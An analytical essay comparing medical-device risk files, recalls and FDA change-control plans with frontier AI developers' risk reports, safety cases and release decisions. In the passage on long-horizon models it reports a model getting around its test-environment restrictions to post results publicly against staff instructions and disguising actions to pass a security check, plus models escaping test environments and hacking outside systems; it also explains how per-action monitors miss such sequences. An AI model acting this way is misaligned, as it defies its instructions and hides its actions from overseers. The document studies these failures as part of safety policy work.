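A device reviewer would therefore want three things on record before the six weeks end: the finding that led to the delay, the result that would allow Anthropic to go ahead, and the name of the person who will decide whether it has that result. The reviewer would also ask what happens if Anthropic doesn't have the result in time. Delay is expensive for a company whose main rival is still releasing models, so the announcement is some evidence that Anthropic was seriously concerned, but it can't show whether the concern has been resolved.

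## Recording the decision and reopening it after release

Device makers keep the reasons for a release in a risk management file, which covers the device from first idea to disposal. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), a reprint of ISO's 2020 guidance, allows the documents to be stored in different systems and formats, as long as the maker can assemble them quickly for an audit or a complaint.

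### From hazard to signature

The file includes the plan, which names the people who can approve risk decisions and describes what information the maker will collect after release. The maker may change the plan but has to record each revision, so readers can see whether a criterion changed.

ISO also requires the maker to be able to trace every hazard it has identified through to the risk that remains. For the infusion pump's key bounce, the entries might look like this:

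| Entry | What the maker records |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drug flows too fast |
| Hazardous situation | The pump reads one keystroke as several during an infusion |
| Risk before the control | Death in 1 in 400,000 infusions (unacceptable) |
| Control | A table of maximum rates for each drug |
| Is it in place? | Yes, in the software version on sale |
| Does it work? | It stops 99 of 100 tenfold errors in tests |
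| Residual risk | Death in 1 in 40 million infusions (accepted after investigation) |

The maker needs separate evidence that a safeguard is in place and that it works. For example, a rate limit that works perfectly in the laboratory protects nobody if the factory ships the pumps with it switched off.

The risk management report, which the maker signs before release, must also confirm that the company has a way to collect and review information once the pump is in use.

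### What reopens the judgment

After release, the maker collects complaints and reports of injuries, and asks users for feedback. ISO expects more of this monitoring for new technologies than for devices with a long history, and may expect follow-up studies of patients. Any of this information can lead the maker to reopen the file.

Suppose hospitals complain that the pump's table lacks many common drugs, and the pump's logs show that nurses bypass it in half of all infusions. The table still stops 99 of 100 tenfold errors when nurses use it, but overall it now stops only about half of them. Although the pump has not changed since the maker signed the report, the risk of death rises from 1 in 40 million infusions to about 1 in 790,000, which is unacceptable in the maker's matrix.

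Complaints alone could not have supported that calculation, because hospitals don't report every error and the maker may not know how many infusions went well. But the complaints gave the maker a reason to look at the logs.

US law also sets deadlines for manufacturers. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if repeated. It has five working days to report if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A recall may follow, which can mean updating the software, adding a warning or taking the product back.

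### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A maker normally has to go back to FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for devices that use AI, because their makers may want to retrain the software every few months. In 2022, Congress let FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission.

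FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled software divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will introduce the update and tell users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the retrained software misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and leave the old version in place.

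For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 462 of 500 bleeds in scans that weren't used to train it, which would show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90% of bleeds. If the maker later wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would need a new submission, because the plan can't give the device a new intended use.

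An AI developer could use the same idea for the updates it makes between major releases. It would have to choose the permitted changes carefully, because an update that seems small, such as a new command-line tool, can greatly increase what a model can do.

### Do the records protect patients?

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Of these, 80 involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route and 21 involved devices with premarket approval. Many devices with serious problems had therefore never needed premarket approval, the more demanding review. These counts don't show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, since FDA clears thousands of them a year and approves only a few dozen new high-risk devices.

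*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of devices that use AI. Of 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

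The 43% figure probably overstates how early problems appear, because many of these devices were only a few years old and had not had time for late recalls. A recall is also ambiguous evidence, because it means both that the review before release missed something and that somebody found it afterwards. The study provides little evidence about change control plans, since it ends just before FDA finalised its guidance on them.

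The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is a clearer case of a record that failed. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. AECL counted only faults such as failing hardware and left out errors in the program itself, on the grounds that it had tested the software extensively. It had also removed some of the independent hardware protection that its earlier machines relied on.

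AECL should have reopened the analysis after the accidents. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, it could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a switch, changed the design, and announced that the machine was safer by at least five orders of magnitude. After another overdose in Texas in March 1986, its engineers told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later it overdosed someone else. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out the cause themselves. If the operator corrected an entry quickly enough, the software left the machine in the wrong configuration.

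These accidents predate ISO 14971, and IEC's software standard is now based on the assumption that the software will fail, so a reviewer today would probably reject the 1983 analysis. But it is harder to write a standard that stops a company from trusting its own risk file more than its customers' reports.

### What AI developers put on record

Anthropic and OpenAI have each created documents that serve some of the purposes of a risk management file. OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026.

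| | Device file | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | OpenAI's safety case guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before release, then kept up to date | Every three to six months | Before a release decision | Before starting or continuing a training run |
| Main question | Is the overall residual risk acceptable? | How much risk remains, by threat and overall? | Has the model crossed a threshold, and do the safeguards work? | Is it safe to go on training? |
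| Benefits | Weighed against the overall residual risk | Must explain whether they justify the risk | No stated role | No stated role |
| Disagreement | No required section | Internal feedback goes to those who approve the report | No stated role | A separate dissent report |
| Who approves | People named in the plan | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
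| What reopens it | Complaints, incidents, design changes | The next report reviews changes and some past decisions | New evidence about the safeguards | Any problem that could invalidate the argument |

Anthropic's reports come closest to the device file. Anthropic requires each one to set out the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the absolute risk that remains. The company can't leave out a large risk on the grounds that other developers' models are equally dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

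The timing is much looser than for a device. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The rules also change often. Anthropic's public log of its policy lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026), so anyone checking a release decision has to know which version applied when it was made.

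The required "risk-benefit determination" resembles the last step of a device review, but Anthropic gives it little space. The table of contents in the February 2026 report lists this determination, the overall risk assessment, the review of past decisions and the appendices as all starting on page 91. The preceding four pages cover the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, such as informing the world about AI. A pump maker can't count its own good influence on the industry as a benefit of the pump. Anthropic counts these broader benefits because it believes safety depends on what all the leading developers do, but this makes the determination very hard to fail, since the same benefits can be set against the risks of almost any model.

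### A safeguard that was switched off

The second report, from August 2026, ran to 186 pages. According to Axios, Anthropic concluded in the report that it had no need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards described there were followed.

The same report disclosed a gap in one important safeguard. Over eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors, about 400,000 a day, without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February, and in August it revised that rating for the worse.

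In a device file, this would be a failure to verify that a control was in place. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have found it, because the filters may have worked perfectly wherever they were on. An index listing every route to the model, with a dated check for each, might have found it. The contractors were presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of the danger.

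Another point in the reports' favour is that they disclosed this. Anthropic's policy commits it to describing noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has reported, and it did so even though this hurt its reputation somewhat. In 2024, it had made a milder admission, that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

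*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings also changed, from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had saturated the best tests.

METR, an outside group, had already found the weak point in that last rating. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it examined the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the tests were saturated, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and they had all agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had disclosed the basis for its conclusion.

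### OpenAI's reports and safety cases

OpenAI splits the record between a Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how the company designed and checked its protections. OpenAI has promised to reassess the safeguards if new evidence emerges, but its description of the process doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. It has a more definite rule for loosening its requirements in response to a rival's release of a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment.

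A safety case would connect the two reports by putting a score and a safeguard test in one argument, so that readers can see which conclusion depends on which result. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the argument still needs a criterion for what is unacceptable. Without one, nobody can check the developer's conclusion, even if the argument is very thorough.

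OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines nevertheless specify that a case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings.

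That plan is better than most of what developers have written about reopening a decision, because it sets the response before anyone knows how inconvenient the pause will be. But it applies to training, and a model that customers already use is harder to pause. The guidelines have no equivalent for released models of the complaint files and recalls used for pumps.

### Writing down disagreement

The guidelines also go further than ISO 14971 by requiring a dissent report from someone outside the team that wrote the safety case. This person looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and the research leader review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

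OpenAI had reason to want a dissent report. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives about security months before the company's models escaped from their test environment. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. A dissent report would have required a written answer before the tests went ahead, though it would not have forced the executives to agree.

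People also have to feel able to write a dissent. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. The letter gives only their side of the dismissals, and it can't show how many colleagues felt this way. But a reader can't tell from a file with no dissent whether everyone agreed or nobody dared to object. Assigning the dissent to a particular person, as the guidelines do, helps a little, since that person is expected to object.

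### A one-page record for an invented model

The record below is for a model that is good at finding software flaws. It uses the test rule and ransomware risk model from earlier, and all results are invented. Each bound has 95% confidence.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria, fixed on 1 March | **Cyberattack:** no more than $20 million a year in additional expected damage, using the highest plausible number of attempts. **Biological weapons:** no known method gets past both the model's refusals and the separate monitor. **Unauthorised action:** upper bound below 1% of test runs. |
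| Evidence, 10 March to 20 April | The model attacked 15 of 100 programs with unknown flaws, so it needs the stronger safeguards. With those in place, 4 of 1,000 attempts at misuse for cyberattack got through (upper bound 0.9%). None of 60 methods got past both biological safeguards. The model took unauthorised action in 1 of 500 runs (upper bound 0.9%). |
| Residual risk by threat | **Cyberattack:** $0.75 million to $7.5 million a year, for 500 to 5,000 attempts, if 1% get through. **Biological weapons:** probability unknown, severity catastrophic, criterion met. **Unauthorised action:** criterion met, but disputed below. |
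| Overall residual risk | Acceptable with restricted access only. The same classifier guards against both kinds of misuse, so one failure could raise both risks. |
| Benefits | In a trial with 20 security teams, the median time to fix a serious flaw was six days, compared with nine using the previous model. |
| Uncertainty | The number of attempts is a guess. One more successful attack in the test would have required testing for the next threshold. Sixty methods are few: the upper bound on the share that would work is 4.9%. |
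| Dissent | An evaluator objects that the model mentioned being tested in 150 of the 500 runs, none of which included unauthorised action. Without them, the result is 1 in 350 and the upper bound is 1.3%, which fails. |
| Decision, 28 April | Release to verified organisations from 5 May, without publishing the weights. In response to the dissent, a person must approve any action the model takes on outside systems. Signed by a named executive. |
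| Changes that need no new decision | Price, interface, and stricter refusals. New tools, longer working time and further training all need new tests. |
| Triggers for review | 13 or more of 1,000 attempts get through in the monthly safeguard test; more than 400 attempts at misuse in a month; any confirmed serious harm; any unauthorised action outside a test. If none occurs, review by 28 October. |

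The dissent matters here because the criterion was badly written. It didn't specify whether to count test runs in which the model recognised the test, and whether the model passes depends on the answer. The executive could have relied on the literal wording. Adding human approval is a reasonable answer for now, but somebody still has to check that it works, and the next plan should specify how to count the runs.

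In July, someone posts a new trick for getting past the safeguards, and 31 of 1,000 attempts get through in the monthly test. At 5,000 attempts a year, the expected damage is now about $23 million, which is over the limit set on 1 March. Staff suspend access to the model's cyber abilities and reopen the entry for cyberattack, without needing to debate whether the trick is serious enough to act on. They also rerun the biological tests, because the same classifier guards against both threats.

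## Systems with no fixed use and no complete list of hazards

A pump maker can complete its risk file because it knows what the pump is for. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines intended use as a product's general purpose, which may show in how the company describes, designs or distributes it. A general-purpose AI model has no purpose as definite as a pump's, so its developer has to find other ways to limit the risk analysis.

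### What an intended use settles

Suppose a company wants to sell its hospital pump for use at home. It has to add hazards to its risk file, such as a child pressing the keys or a power cut at night. The users will be patients and relatives who may never have operated a pump, so the company has to test it with people like them, in ordinary homes. The benefit also changes, because patients may avoid a hospital stay. The company has to redo much of the file, but it can finish, because the new use is as definite as the old one.

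| Step | Hospital pump | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Work through the ways a drug could reach the patient at the wrong rate | Users can ask for almost anything, so the list never ends |
| Describe the users | Trained nurses, and some patients | Anyone with access, including people who want to cause harm |
| Choose the tests | Sample the drugs, rates and errors found on a ward | Nobody can draw a representative sample of future requests |
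| Weigh the benefit | Compare treatment with and without the pump | Add up unrelated benefits to very different people |

Device makers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Even a developer that did so could miss some.

### Generative AI in medical devices

FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices that use generative AI. Its 2024 paper for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, gives the example of an app that tells users whether studies have found interactions between a herb and a drug. FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against such apps because they pose little risk. A generative version with the same stated purpose might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice.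 Similarly, software meant to summarise a doctor's appointment might add a diagnosis the doctor never made. FDA uses a product's intended use to decide whether it is a device, how strictly to regulate it and what evidence to ask for, so all three become uncertain if the software can go beyond that use.

At the committee's second meeting, in November 2025, FDA made the problem manageable by asking about one hypothetical product. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. FDA then widened the use step by step, supposing that the company would sell the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression without a clinician, extend it to other conditions, and offer it to children and adolescents. Committee members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms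 than moderate or severe depression. They suggested trials to show that the autonomous version works as well as one with human involvement, and warned against letting the product's function drift from its intended use.

This approach works because each step adds a specific use. But FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, the kind of tools frontier developers sell.

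In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices instead of the draft guidance that many companies expected. In it, FDA warns that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It would evaluate the finished device as users will encounter it, not just the underlying model.

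Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that this plan doesn't cover how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though a device's pass marks should come from those requirements. FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

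The question is still open. When FDA spoke to the trade news site MedTech Dive after publishing the discussion paper, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A pilot programme, however, lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, and one of them offers therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

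Testing the finished product is a reasonable approach for a company that builds a depression chatbot on someone else's model. It helps the model's developer much less, because people also use the model directly, for purposes that no device maker will test.

### How the EU AI Act divides AI systems

The EU's AI Act has different rules for these two kinds of company. Its rules for high-risk systems depend largely on a system's intended purpose, such as deciding who gets a job or a place in education. The provider has to identify the risks from using the system for that purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them in much the same order as a device maker does, and judge the remaining risks acceptable, both individually and overall.

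*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) found that the European Commission's draft AI Act closely followed the wording of the medical device regulation, including the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible". But the draft left out the device regulation's limit on that duty, which is that reducing a risk must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this omission would encourage companies to obscure their reasons for not reducing risks further. Some consultants had already advised device makers to keep their analysis of costs in a separate document. The final Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which gives engineers a limit, but it still doesn't mention a benefit-risk ratio.

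General-purpose models fall under a different chapter of the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't require these developers to start from an intended purpose or to show that each residual risk is acceptable. The voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap, because signatories commit to deciding whether the systemic risks are acceptable.

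If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the tool falls under the high-risk rules. This division makes sense for hiring errors, since the company knows its applicants and can test for these errors. It offers little protection against someone who uses the model directly to attack a network, because no company is in between to do the analysis. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that companies may try to game the definitions in such schemes to reduce their regulatory burden.

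### Restricting access to create an intended use

A developer can give a general-purpose model something like an intended use by controlling who has access and what they may do with it. For example, it could limit access to approved security teams that test software they own, much as OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The developer can then describe its users, test the model on their work and measure how much it helps them. In the ransomware model, restricting access would also reduce the number of misuse attempts.

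The developer then has to enforce the limits. Koopman and Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety arguments traditionally cover a specific application in a specific environment, and often rely on a person to keep the system within those bounds, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has no one to do this, so it has to recognise its own limits and respond safely if something unexpected pushes it beyond them.

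Stopping when a system can't continue safely can itself cause harm. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. A car that stops may be less likely to crash but may block a fire engine. An AI agent that stops halfway through repairing a hospital's computer system could leave it unusable. The developer should therefore test whether users can get help outside the approved use and what happens when its safeguards cut them off.

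Restricting access is probably the best remedy available for a model with one especially dangerous ability, but it leaves that ability intact. An approved employee can still misuse the model, and a thief can steal an account. Restricting access also denies the model's benefits to everyone else, including small organisations that may have the weakest defences. The developer should consider that loss before deciding how long to keep the restrictions.

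### Hazards missing from the list

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could work on a problem for long periods without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's tests had not captured.

In one task, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. But the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results. In another task, the model disguised what it was doing to get past a security check. OpenAI's usual controls judged one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence could look acceptable.

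OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

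This is how a device maker should respond to a hazard missing from its file, and the limited release kept the consequences small. But the replay covered failures OpenAI already knew about. The company published no count of sessions or failures, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model might still fail in some new way.

Such a count would allow a rough estimate of how often failures missing from the list will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on Alan Turing's idea. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If staff review 10,000 sessions and find 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure is about 5 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, the developer should at first expect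 about 500 a day with failures missing from its list. The estimate assumes that future users resemble past ones, and it does not measure how severe the new failures will be.

Staged release limits how much harm these failures do before somebody notices. If N sessions pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, so the next stage, with M sessions, could have up to about 3M/N serious failures on average. That comes to 30 if each stage is ten times as large as the last, and 6 if each is twice as large. Growing from 10,000 sessions to 10 million takes ten stages with doubling instead of three with tenfold growth, so the developer has to choose between speed and the number of people it might harm.

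Staged release works for failures that appear quickly and can be corrected. It works less well if the people who would do the most damage don't get access until the final stage.

### Misusers who adapt

People who want to misuse an AI model look for whatever its safeguards miss, whereas a pump's keypad fault doesn't change when the maker adds a safeguard. Suppose 4 of 1,000 test attempts get past the model's safeguards. An attacker who tries 500 different methods, each with an independent 0.4% chance of working, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996^500). The attacker can then reuse the method that worked, so the 0.4% rate no longer predicts how often later attempts will succeed.

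Monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the developer suspends the account after 5% of blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the suspension falls to about 7%. This gain disappears if the attacker can freely open new accounts, so monitoring works much better when the developer also verifies users' identities.

Failure rates are also a poor basis for the developer's criterion, because they depend on which attacks the testers chose. The developer could instead pay outside experts to attack the safeguards continuously, and record how long they take to find each new method. It could decide in advance to restrict access if that time falls below, say, 100 hours. Attackers may be more skilled or more patient than the experts, so the limit needs a margin. But the developer could see from a falling search time that its safeguards are getting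 weaker, perhaps before anyone causes harm.

### Abilities that grow after release

Unlike a pump, an AI model can become more capable after release, because users give it better tools, find better ways to instruct it or train it further. A change control plan covers only the maker's own changes. In 2024, FDA said it had never authorised an AI device whose model continues to change in use. Lenz notes that FDA's quality rules call for new checks when the maker changes the design, although a generative device's performance can drift without a design change.

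A developer can allow for growth in a model's capabilities after release by treating the safety margin as a period of time. Suppose experts judge that a model would be dangerous if it could attack 10% of a set of programs, and the model can attack 3% at release. If better tools and methods double that share every four months, it will pass 10% in about seven months, so the developer should repeat the test with the latest tools well before then, for example every three months.

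Nobody knows the real rate of growth in advance, and it would slow as users approached the limit of what the model can do. Progress between models gives some idea of how quickly a margin can disappear. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, scores on one kind of hacking challenge rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for another OpenAI model that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold. This avoids the need to predict growth, but any model that turns out to be weaker will have unnecessary safeguards.

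### Weights that nobody can recall

A pump maker can ask hospitals to return a faulty pump, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. But once a developer publishes the weights, people can keep copies and remove any safeguards built into the model. Published information is also hard to take back, as a harmless case involving OpenAI's long-running model showed. The company quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but others had already seen the method it described, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited the post.

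The developer should therefore assess a model with published weights as if its safeguards stopped nobody. The safety margin also has to last for as long as people use the copies. At the growth rate above, the model's share of successful attacks would rise 64-fold in two years. To stay below 10% for those two years, the model could successfully attack no more than about 0.16% of programs at release. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,900 test programs without a successful attack. Constant doubling for two years is a pessimistic assumption, but even with four doublings, the limit at release would be about 0.6%.

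Publishing weights also makes any mistake more expensive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer missed a dangerous ability that would cause $10 million in damage a month. If the developer runs the model itself, it might notice and switch the model off after two months, so the expected damage is $1 million. If people can go on using copies for five years, the expected damage is $30 million. Publication would then have to bring at least $29 million in extra benefits to be worthwhile.

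Those benefits can be real, because published weights let researchers study a model closely and let defenders use it without a company's permission. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, as arguing that AI safety will be solved "in the open" with broad access for every defender. This is a strong argument for publishing models whose worst uses are limited, or whose abilities are already widely available.

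A developer unsure whether to publish a model's weights could first run the model on its own servers for a fixed period, then publish them if no warning sign appears. By then, other published models may have similar abilities, so this one would add less risk. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can rise with each release. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. A limit on the abilities of published models would prevent this gradual rise, provided developers don't raise the limit each time a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

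### Harm before any release decision

During internal testing in July 2026, an OpenAI model caused a security breach at Hugging Face. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a similar incident disclosed by Meta, in which a model it was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company's error gave the model internet access. A release decision would have come too late to prevent either incident.

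Testing itself adds to the danger, because testers elicit a model's capabilities by removing its refusals and giving it tools. More thorough tests therefore need better containment.

Device makers face a similar decision earlier, when they first try a product on patients. FDA approved the design of the Maestro trial in 2011, nearly four years before it approved the implant. AI developers could likewise require a separate decision before they start a large training run, connect a model to tools or let their own staff use it. Each decision needs its own criterion, because a model that is safe to test without internet access may not be safe to test with it.

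One usable criterion comes from device standards, which may require a product to stay safe when any single part fails. In August 2026, OpenAI described network controls with the same aim. Compromising one component should not be enough for an attacker or a model to reach the internet or other internal networks without permission. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training runs that used tools because it focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest.

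A model that can get through one barrier probably has some of the skills it needs to get through a second, so the second may add less protection than a developer would expect from its failure rate. The developer should test the barriers together, using a model at least as capable as the one it wants to contain.

### Risks that do not average out

If a pump seriously injures one patient in every 50,000 infusions, a million infusions will cause about 20 serious injuries, usually between 12 and 29. The maker can compare the number that occur with its estimate and correct the pump if the estimate was too low.

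Now suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people. The average is again 20 deaths a year, but in almost every year there are none. The developer would learn almost nothing from years without an attack, and it might not get a chance to correct its estimate after the first one.

Risk doesn't average out over more users if one event can affect all of them. Koopman and Widen describe a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded many driverless taxis on a different street. Copies of an AI model have even more in common because they have the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

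Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An hourly limit suits aircraft because such a failure normally involves only one aircraft. An AI developer should instead set its limit for the whole release over a year, and report the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

The developer can also limit the damage one failure could do. For instance, it could cap how many outside systems an account can reach in a day, or automatically stop all copies of an agent if several behave strangely at once.

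Near misses can provide some of the evidence that a clean record doesn't. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards. In a year, 40 attempts get past the first, and two of those also get past the second. If the third safeguard stops the same share as the second, 19 out of 20, then about 0.1 attempts a year will get past all three, or one every ten years. That is 100 times the annual chance of 1 in 1,000, and the developer would have this estimate within a year, without waiting for a disaster. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two near misses, and it covers only attacks along paths the developer already monitors.

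## Who bears the risk and who decides how much is acceptable

A patient on an infusion pump bears most of the pump's risk and gets most of its benefit. The patient can also refuse treatment, so it makes sense for the FDA to ask what risks reasonable patients would accept.

Consent to device risks is never complete. An unconscious patient can't consent, and few patients know anything about a pump's keypad. Scattered X-rays also reach hospital staff, who get no treatment in return, though the hospital pays and trains them and gives them shields.

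The people who face the worst harm from a frontier model may have had no choice about taking the risk. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer may never have used the model or heard of its developer.

### When the benefits exceed the harm

Suppose a model saves 50 million users $40 each a year, or $2 billion in total, and enables attacks that cause $200 million in damage. If the users shared the damage equally, each would still be $36 better off, and most would probably accept this. But suppose the damage falls on 2,000 people who don't use the model. They lose $100,000 each so that other people can gain $40. The total benefit and damage are the same in both cases, so we can't judge whether the risk is acceptable from the totals alone.

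Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because any one person could then block any model. We already let drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. Delay can also hurt people who never agreed to it. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people who never use a model could gain a lot from it.

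One answer is to cap the risk a developer may impose on anyone, whatever the benefits. A cap protects the 2,000 people in the example, but it is hard to specify. A limit of one death per million people per year would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year across 8 billion people. It would also treat 8,000 separate deaths every year the same as a one in a million annual chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk is identical. A separate limit on the probability of very large disasters would fix this, but developers would have to share it. If ten companies each ran five models with a 1 in 10,000 chance per model per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 in 200 a year.

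Another answer is social cost-benefit analysis, which counts gains and losses to everyone, including people who don't use the model. It would allow a cure despite a tiny risk, and it can be combined with compensation. In the example, the developer could charge users $4 each and pay the victims $200 million, leaving everyone at least as well off as before. But money can't compensate the dead, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. This approach therefore suits repairable harms such as ransomware much better than epidemics.

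Elected governments could also set the limit, which would give many of the people at risk a say. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds. US device law already works roughly this way, since Congress wrote the benefit-risk test and FDA applies it. However, an AI-assisted attack could kill people in countries that had no vote on the limit, and elections rarely produce precise instructions. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought US voters had shown in the November midterms that they were unhappy about AI. That may persuade Congress to act, but Congress would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

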